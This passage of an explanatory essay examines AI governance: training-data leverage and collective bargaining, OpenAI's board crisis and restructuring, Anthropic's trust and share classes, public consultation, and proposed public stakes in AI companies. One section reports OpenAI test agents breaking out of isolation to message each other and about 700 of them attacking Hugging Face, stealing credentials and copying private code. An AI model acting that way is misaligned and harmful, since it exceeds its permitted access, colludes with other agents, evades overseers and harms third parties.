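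The United States has no equivalent reform. In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring express consent for training, which would establish a property rule. In March 2026, the White House said it considered training lawful but would leave the question to the courts.

### One refusal and three million refusals

Even a firm right to refuse would give an individual author little influence. In the music publishers' case, Anthropic says that it needed essentially all the text on the public web to train Claude, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). If so, any one song or novel is a tiny part of the total. (Some people conclude from the breadth of this material that the public should own part of the companies.)

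The scaling equation that Kasy cites makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. In that equation, the part of a model's error that depends on data is proportional to 1/D^0.28, where D is the amount of data. If owners withdraw a fraction f of the data, that part of the error rises by

(1 − f)^−0.28 − 1

Suppose a developer trains a model only on seven million books of equal length and quality, and loses $10 million for every 1 per cent rise in this error.

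| Who refuses | Rise in error | Cost to the developer | Cost per book withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author with one book | 0.000004% | $40 | $40 |
| Owners of 10% of the books | 3% | $30 million | $43 |
| Owners of half the books | 21% | $214 million | $61 |
| Owners of 90% of the books | 91% | $905 million | $144 |

The dollar figures are invented, but the pattern follows from the equation. A book is worth more to the developer when many others are also missing, because fewer remain to replace it. Legal costs matter even more at the start, because nobody will hire a lawyer to negotiate over $40, but a group that can cost the developer $30 million can afford a team of lawyers. The example also treats all books as equally valuable. A smaller group could have more leverage if it held books that others could not replace, such as most recent cardiology textbooks.

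In his ruling, Alsup reasoned that because training needs so many books, using any one of them was about as reasonable as using another. But when Anthropic argued that the loss from one pirated book was too small to matter, he replied that a court has to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Authors could therefore combine their losses from piracy, but the ruling gave them no similar way to combine their objections about consent.

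### Bargaining over data as a group

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people who produce information should negotiate with AI companies together. Journalists, scientists or illustrators would assign rights over their data to an organisation they trust, which would bargain over payment, permitted uses and what the company must report. It would also try to stop companies from getting the same data without negotiating.

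Their economic argument starts from the fact that information is expensive to produce and almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Copyright, secrecy and the work of extracting anything useful from large amounts of text have kept the price up. AI removes much of that work. A small biotech firm and a giant one could both have a model read every published paper on enzymes, but only the giant could afford to build the factory. The rewards from public knowledge would then go to those with the most capital, so investors would pool their money to get a larger share, and larger pools would do better still.

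Vincent and colleagues call the extreme result a "capital singularity", in which one or very few actors hold financial, informational and market power. They think any actor that won such a race would have had to neglect safety and public accountability.

The capital singularity is more useful as a description of incentives than as a forecast. The paper gives reasons to expect this process but doesn't estimate how fast or how far it would go. It acknowledges that past evidence is unclear on whether larger pools of capital earn higher returns, but predicts that with AI they will. That prediction might be wrong, because large firms also protect old products and make decisions slowly, and cheap AI may help a small rival as much as it helps them.

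Antitrust law is the first obstacle to the bargaining plan. If five thousand freelance illustrators agree on a minimum price for training data, an American court may treat them as competitors fixing prices. Employees can bargain together because labour law exempts them, but that exemption generally does not cover freelancers. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create a safe harbour, under which such groups would not be breaking the law if they met certain conditions.

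Collective bargaining would probably move training data away from individual consent and towards a liability rule with better prices, under which companies can use a work without permission as long as they pay for it. Music licensing in the United States already works in a similar way. The American societies ASCAP and BMI license millions of songs on behalf of their members, under court orders that date from 1941. If a radio station and a society cannot agree on a fee, a judge sets one. Songwriters get paid, but a society in effect cannot refuse a station that is willing to pay the judge's price.

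In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to consider letting copyright owners negotiate together without antitrust liability. It also asked Congress not to address whether AI companies need a licence to train on copyrighted work. Until that question is settled, permission to bargain may not help copyright owners much, because a guild cannot withhold books if anyone may buy a copy and train on it.

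A more serious objection is that paying for data could strengthen the largest companies. A start-up could not have afforded the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in the Bartz settlement. Vincent and colleagues suggest that some groups might share their data freely with everyone except market leaders. That would answer the objection if the groups could manage without the leaders' money. They also concede that organised labour could create a harmful cartel of its own. The groups would also have to decide who represents whom. Two objectors to the Bartz settlement already feared that its dispute process would favour publishers over authors.

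The paper expresses doubt about two alternatives to bargaining. One is government regulation, which may not work well enough given AI companies' political influence and the difficulty of coordinating between countries. The other is open models, which may not spread power by themselves because people still need capital to profit from them. Both doubts also apply to bargaining. AI companies could lobby against a safe harbour as they could against regulation, and they could avoid a national guild by training models abroad.

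### How much leverage data still gives

Alsup accepted in his ruling that Anthropic could have trained its models without books, for instance by paying staff to write good examples and spending more on computing. The cost of such substitutes limits what authors can charge, and that cost has been falling.

Synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training, is the cheapest substitute in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, but it has been less reliable for other material. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models repeatedly trained on earlier models' output gradually lost the rarer features of the original human data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) showed that this did not happen if developers kept the human data and added the synthetic data to it.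 Since AI companies already have the old books, they may need fewer new ones than some authors hope.

AI companies still pay for some data. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 per title for a three-year training licence to a technology company, and asked each author for consent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. These prices are hard to interpret, because a licence can also protect the buyer from a lawsuit or let it show articles to its users. But they suggest that those who keep producing something new have the most leverage, since synthetic data cannot supply news such as the result of yesterday's election.

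Companies also get new data from their own users. Vincent and colleagues describe this as billions of small exchanges of data for service, in which each person has almost no bargaining power. They want collective bargaining to cover these exchanges. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms to let it train on people's conversations with Claude unless they opted out. The notice showed existing users a training switch that was already on. Turning it off kept a user's own conversations out of training, but Anthropic could still train on the conversations of everyone who left it on and clicked "Accept".

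## OpenAI and Anthropic: who can overrule a frontier lab's management

Users who disliked Anthropic's new training terms could turn the setting off or leave, but they could not make the company's managers reconsider. Directors are supposed to have that power, because they can dismiss a chief executive. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have given a body other than their ordinary shareholders the right to choose most or all of the company's directors. OpenAI's directors tried to dismiss their chief executive in November 2023, and most of those who voted to do so left the board within the week.

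### The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations could not pay for ever larger models, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had a legal duty to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, even if investors lost money.

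By 2023 Microsoft had reportedly committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four of them could remove Altman.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call. They also removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Stokel-Walker recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) that their public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board. The statement gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.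 Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed him.

On Saturday, investors pressed the board to take Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that sale was now in doubt. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices.

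On Sunday, Altman came to the office on a visitor's badge to negotiate. The talks failed. Murati had sided with Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Shortly before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

On Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The board had reportedly discussed a merger with Anthropic, but no merger followed.

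Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman agreed to give up his own board seat for the time being and to accept an investigation. The law firm that carried it out reported in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. It found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it. Altman then rejoined the board.

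Nobody had seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman, but the board could not make employees stay. Suppose an engineer was planning to sell $1 million of shares in the Thrive deal. If the board won, the sale might collapse and many of her colleagues would leave. If she signed the letter and the board gave way, she could sell. If she signed and the board held out, she could do similar work at Microsoft. She risked little by signing, and each new signature made it harder for OpenAI to survive without the people who had signed. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so it could have carried on without the board's approval.

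Employees had reasons besides money to support Altman. Many liked him, and the board never told them what he had done. The board might have kept more of their support if it had published its reasons, warned Microsoft and lined up a successor. The episode is therefore strong evidence that formal authority over a lab can fail within days, but weaker evidence that it always would. It also complicates the idea of staff as a check on management, because OpenAI's staff used their leverage to protect the chief executive from the board that was supposed to oversee him.

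### What Delaware and California required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education, with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the plan. American charities answer to state attorneys general, so OpenAI answered to those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because a $40 billion investment round led by SoftBank could shrink to $20 billion if the company did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

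In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new company, and Microsoft received about 27 per cent. Employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns.

The foundation's control does not come from its 26 per cent. It holds a special class of shares that lets its board appoint every director of the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records what OpenAI promised the state, describes this power of appointment as the foundation's "sole" power. It also gives the foundation power to remove directors, but without calling that power exclusive. Other terms include these:

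- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair must sit only on the foundation's board, and at least one more director had to do the same within a year.
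- The foundation must warn the attorney general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission.
- The company must publish a report each year on its progress toward the mission.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced similar terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), after reviewing the plans for more than a year. California can take disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot end that agreement without the state's consent, and members of the public have no rights under it.

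This is the clearest case of outsiders overruling a frontier lab's management. The two attorneys general owned no shares in OpenAI and supplied none of its computers, but OpenAI changed its plan because they had a legal power over charities that long predates AI. That counts against the view that rights are worth only as much as their holder's usefulness. But OpenAI's deadline gave the two states leverage they no longer have, and investors got what they most wanted, the end of the cap on their returns.

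In the same month, OpenAI's board lost the power to decide on its own when the company had reached AGI. Under the earlier contract with Microsoft, that decision would have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology. The new terms required an expert panel to verify any claim of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first (Fortune, 2025).

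Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued to enforce its original mission, arguing that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk was also an awkward representative of the public, because he runs a competing AI company. After the verdict, the two attorneys general remain the outsiders best placed to hold the foundation to its mission.

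### A committee that can halt a release

After an internal group assesses the risks, OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The foundation's committee can overrule that decision. The best evidence so far that it does comes from the Musk trial, where the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said there had been no pushback.

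Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen had argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because nobody had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. Kolter's testimony weakens that claim, and would weaken it more if OpenAI had said which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what changed as a result.

In July 2026 the committee's powers did not prevent a serious failure. About 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation during tests, found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop them. After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.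 The committee's power to halt releases did not help because the models were still in testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it can intervene only in problems it hears about.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's first ten months under the agreements and could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the review found no sign that they had their own staff. They are in a similar position to the busy manager in Aghion and Tirole's model, who can overrule her analysts but rarely knows enough to do it.

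The review's other main complaint was that everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the second director to sit only on the foundation's board, a few weeks before the deadline for doing so. He may observe the company's board meetings but not vote in them. Christiano was earlier one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, so he has had a formal role in overseeing both companies.

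OpenAI argues that the new structure keeps the nonprofit in charge and makes it rich. The Macau Daily Times' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, presented the change as a simplification. The foundation promised $25 billion in grants for health and for protection against AI's cybersecurity risks, and by September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion. Without a successful company, the nonprofit would have had neither the money nor a frontier lab to influence. Critics worry that the foundation will end up just giving money away. At the Musk trial, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. That is hard to reconcile with an agreement that makes a committee of the foundation responsible for overseeing the company on safety.

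### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Anthropic has said it wanted more than this because the law allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answer to the public. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the special class of shares that gives the trust its power.

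The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees, and trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, listed four trustees in October: Neil Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who admires the trust as an experiment, called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in his interview with Stokel-Walker.

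One of the trust's four board seats was also empty, because a director had resigned in May. This left the trust's directors with three of the board's six votes. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that chief executive Dario Amodei could break ties on ordinary matters under the company's charter as it stood in early October. He could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, where he had a conflict of interest, but a tie would have left him in his job anyway. The trust could restore its majority whenever it filled the seat.

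When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to disclose who could vote on what. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, only one of which was offered to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | One per share |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
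| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |

The founders' single share carries no right to profits, but it has 50.1 per cent of the vote for the three board seats that the trust does not fill, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

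The founders and employees also have a check on the trust. For one of the trust's four directors, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's nomination, or a removal that doesn't allege misconduct, and send the question to a vote of employees. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Listed companies normally keep managers off such committees, but Anthropic qualifies for an exemption because the trust controls its board.

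Three directors chosen by the founders and one whom the employees prefer would make a majority of the seven-member board. This is presumably why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and none of the four trustees is best known for work on AI safety. If the trust replaced the employees' preferred director with someone they distrusted, they could vote on the change without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

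Ordinary shareholders have no easy way to change any of this. When Anthropic created the trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise over time. loops found no such clause in the charter and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Under the 2026 arrangement, according to Stokel-Walker, any change needs substantial agreement among several parties. The exact threshold matters because a trust that 60 per cent of votes could abolish would be much weaker than one that required 90 per cent.

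The founders' extra votes are meant to end once most of the founders have left. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile investor could not replace all the directors at once. The trust would still choose a majority of the directors.

It is less clear who at Anthropic can stop a dangerous model. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a Wall Street Journal report that Bilanz published in German (2026), describes an opaque trust that can stop company decisions, but the trust's main power is over who sits on the board. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and the trust could then press its directors to intervene. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required managers to let the board decide about a powerful model. OpenAI's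 rules are stronger here because they name a committee that can halt a release, though Anthropic's rules provide more independence from the company because its trustees do not also sit on the board they oversee.

### What public shareholders can do

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and founder control does protect research from investors who want quick returns. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts this advantage but points out that the same small group will decide what Claude may be used for, whoever buys the shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the structure to that of The New York Times, where a family trust has long chosen most of the directors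 so that shareholders cannot interfere with the newspaper.

Public shareholders do gain something from the listing. Anthropic must now publish regular accounts and disclose serious risks, and this information is available to everyone. Delaware law also lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purposes. In a listed company they need to hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, which a pension fund could easily do. A translator who lost her work to Claude could not sue on this ground, although the law requires directors to consider people like her. Buying shares is a poor substitute for a vote, and a government that took a stake in an AI company would face the same question about which votes came with it.

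The listing may also add to the pressure for profit, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) warned. Anthropic's big partners hold non-voting shares, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent. But a partner can have influence without a vote, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. Rijo also found that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. A trustee who wanted to hold back a profitable model would have to consider how that might affect the company's funding, even though Google would have no say in the decision.

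OpenAI reportedly also plans to sell shares to the public, in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the foundation's power to appoint directors and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the sale.

### Safety staff who resign

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

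These resignations drew much public attention, but neither company gave way as OpenAI's board had when 700 people threatened to leave together. A lab can replace one researcher, no matter how senior. The resignations probably have more effect by informing outsiders, such as legislators and attorneys general, who otherwise depend on what the companies choose to publish.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. They might have real leverage if hundreds left at once, but if they leave one at a time, the labs may just lose their best internal critics, as Hirschman feared public schools would. At Anthropic, for example, a critic who resigns would presumably lose the vote that employees may get on one of the trust's directors.

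### Asking the public how a model should behave

Both companies have also asked ordinary people what their models should do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to judge its own answers. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, cast 38,252 votes on possible principles and contributed 1,127 statements of their own.

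A simple majority would have let a large group outvote a small one every time. The researchers used an online platform, Polis, that sorts participants into groups according to how they vote, then scores each statement by multiplying together a figure for each group:

(agreeing votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

Suppose a group of 500 people and a group of 200 vote on two statements. The first statement wins 450 votes in the large group but only 60 in the small one, so it scores about 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. The second wins 70 per cent of each group and scores about 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The second ranks higher because both groups like it, even though the first has more support overall, 73 per cent against 70.

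The researchers removed duplicates, reworded the most widely accepted statements as instructions and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the resulting model showed less bias than a comparison model across nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The experiment is now three years old and used a small model and only American participants.

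The participants' influence ended with their votes. Anthropic decided what to ask, how to turn the answers into training instructions, and what to do with the result. It did not base its products on the public's constitution, but in 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways of collecting public views, and it later set up a team for what it calls collective alignment. In August 2025 it published a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to difficult requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, the company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

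There is a decent case for such surveys because they reach people in countries whose governments have no authority over any frontier lab, and they can reveal that a company's staff have misjudged what most users find reasonable. But the company can ignore results it dislikes with little consequence. The people who ranked answers for OpenAI could not appeal against a rejected change or vote out the managers who rejected it. The parents who objected to New York's draft guidelines had no veto either, but they could vote against the mayor.

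## The proposal for a public stake in AI companies

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to transfer half of every large AI company in the country to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund held on behalf of the public. The bill is meant to give Americans what shareholders usually have, a claim on a company's profits and a vote on who runs it. The surveys that OpenAI and Anthropic have run give the public neither. President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have also talked about public stakes in AI companies, though mostly as a source of income.

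An income right entitles its holder to a share of the money, and a control right to a share in the decisions. A holder often has one without the other. Anthropic's trust chooses most of the company's directors but has no financial interest in it, while the partners that hold its non-voting shares have a financial interest but no vote on directors.

### What the Sanders bill would do

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would create a tax that companies pay in newly issued shares, so that the public ends up with exactly half of each company. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis by a centre-right think tank, explains. In general, a company with N shares that must give away a fraction t of itself has to issue

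N × t / (1 − t)

new shares. Someone who owned 10 of the original 100 shares would still own 10, but out of 200, so her stake would fall from 10 per cent to 5.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also taxes every later issue of shares to keep the public's stake at half. If a lab raises $10 billion by selling new shares, the company is worth $10 billion more. The fund still owns half of it, so the fund gains $5 billion at the expense of the earlier private owners. Labs raise money often, so this second tax could matter nearly as much to their investors as the first.

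The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. These include developers of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, as well as companies in data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics. A firm that sold $201 million worth of warehouse robots in a year would owe half its shares even if it had never trained a large model, while one that sold $199 million worth would owe nothing and have a strong reason not to grow past the threshold.

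AI companies with other businesses would have only 90 days to separate them from their AI business. The separated companies could not share directors or own each other's shares, and the AI company could not lend to the others. Google would have to split Gemini from its search engine, which already uses AI for its summaries. Read literally, the rule would also make Microsoft give up its stake in OpenAI.

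A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint seven commissioners for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own shares in AI companies or take a job with one for five years after leaving. The bill would require them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but it does not rank these goals.

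The fund would receive half of every class of shares, so a company could not pay the tax with non-voting stock alone. The bill appears to cover even the special shares that let the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust choose directors. If so, each would have to share that right with the commission.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each board. The bill provides for only as many directors as the fund's shares can elect, and it has no rule for breaking a tie. Half the votes are enough to block a proposal but not to pass one, so if the commission and the private shareholders disagreed about a director, neither could elect its candidate.

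Sanders told reporters that the commissioners could work to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But the commissioners would sit on the boards of AI developers, and most such decisions are made by the companies that use AI. Uber, for example, decides whether to replace its customer service staff, while the developer only sells it the tool. The commission could press a lab not to sell a product for call centres, which would affect every customer at once, but it could not bargain over the jobs at any one of them.

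### What the dividend would come to

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5 per cent annual payout would give every American more than $1,000. With a population of about 340 million, the sum is:

$7 trillion × 0.05 = $350 billion

$350 billion / 340 million = $1,029 a person

If AI shares lost half their value, the payout would fall to $175 billion, or about $515 each. A crash partway through the year would have a smaller effect at first, because the bill uses the average of the fund's month-end values. If share prices halved after six months, that year's payment would be about $772.

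These figures are upper limits. The bill only authorises Congress to spend up to 5 per cent a year, less the fund's running costs, and Congress could spend the money on housing or health care instead of sending it to households.

The fund would also need cash. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. Companies would normally have to pay private shareholders the same dividend per share as the fund, so to give the fund $350 billion, they would have to pay out $700 billion in total. S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

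A sensible voter might not count on receiving the cheque for at least the first few years. The $7 trillion estimate also implies companies worth a combined $14 trillion. OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion is only 6 per cent of that, so most of the money would have to come from other companies, presumably chipmakers and the largest technology groups.

### Smaller stakes, with fewer votes

In April 2026, OpenAI published its own proposal, a Public Wealth Fund to which companies would donate shares. The fund's returns "could be distributed directly to citizens" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory", and OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to them by June. Sanders told reporters he wanted to go further than Altman by giving the public "the ability to stand up and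 say no".

Altman first pitched a public stake to Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the proposed stake was 5 per cent of OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) based that valuation on the company's March funding round. According to Quartz (2026), the plan would also have Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large AI companies each contribute 5 per cent. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that Anthropic, Google and Meta had not indicated that they would.

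At the Sanders bill's payout rate, a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would pay each American about $6 a year. If every company in Sanders's $14 trillion estimate gave 5 per cent, the payment would be about $103 a year. Neither stake would give the public much control, and the one in OpenAI would give almost none because its foundation appoints the directors.

Trump ordered his officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, without mentioning AI. In June 2026 he said that "pieces could be given to the American public", and Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump prefers equity to cash payments. But Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that no formal fund exists and that a president cannot create one by executive order. A deal with the AI labs would probably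 also need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which described the talks in July as very preliminary.

The government has meanwhile taken stakes in more than a dozen other companies. In August 2025 it acquired 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most or all of it in grants already awarded. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. By July 2026 the shares had risen nearly 400 per cent, although other chip stocks had also risen. The deal does not entitle households to any of the gain. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, the government holds a "golden share" that pays no dividend but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

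| Arrangement | Public's stake | Income | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% of each company | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year | Half the votes in every class |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | No fixed size | Possible payments to citizens | No veto for the public |
| Altman's reported offer | 5% of each large lab | Possible payments to households | Too few votes to decide anything |
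| Intel | 9.9% | Gains belong to the government | No board seat |
| U.S. Steel | One golden share | None | Veto over certain decisions |

A government can also influence a company without formal rights in it. Two weeks before the Intel deal, when the government owned none of the company's shares, Trump publicly called on its chief executive to resign. A president who can award contracts and block exports already has leverage over a company, and a small stake might add little to it.

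Of these plans, only the Sanders bill would give the public a substantial formal say over AI companies. Roll Call wrote in June that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and Trump could veto it if it did. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

### How Norway and Alaska run their funds

Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as precedents. Both are good precedents for sharing income but poor ones for control.

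Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it keeps politicians at some distance from its oil fund, which is now worth more than $2 trillion. Parliament makes the law, the finance ministry writes the investment rules, and the central bank manages the money. The fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in any listed company. It publishes its votes before shareholder meetings. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year through the ordinary budget, and citizens receive no direct payments.

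Even so, owning technology shares has affected Norwegian policy. An ethics council recommends which companies the fund should exclude, and the central bank decides. In November 2025 parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in some of the biggest American technology companies.

Alaska's fund dates from 1976, when voters amended the state constitution to set aside at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. The governor appoints all six trustees of the corporation that invests the money. The legislature cannot spend the principal, and since 2018 it has limited its annual withdrawals, now to 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five years. The Sanders bill uses the same percentage but averages the value over one year, so its payments would vary more from year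 to year.

Alaska's dividend has depended on political support. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts Alaska's fund at more than $89 billion, so an annual withdrawal of 5 per cent is roughly $4 billion. The 2025 dividends cost less than $1 billion, and most of the rest pays for state government.

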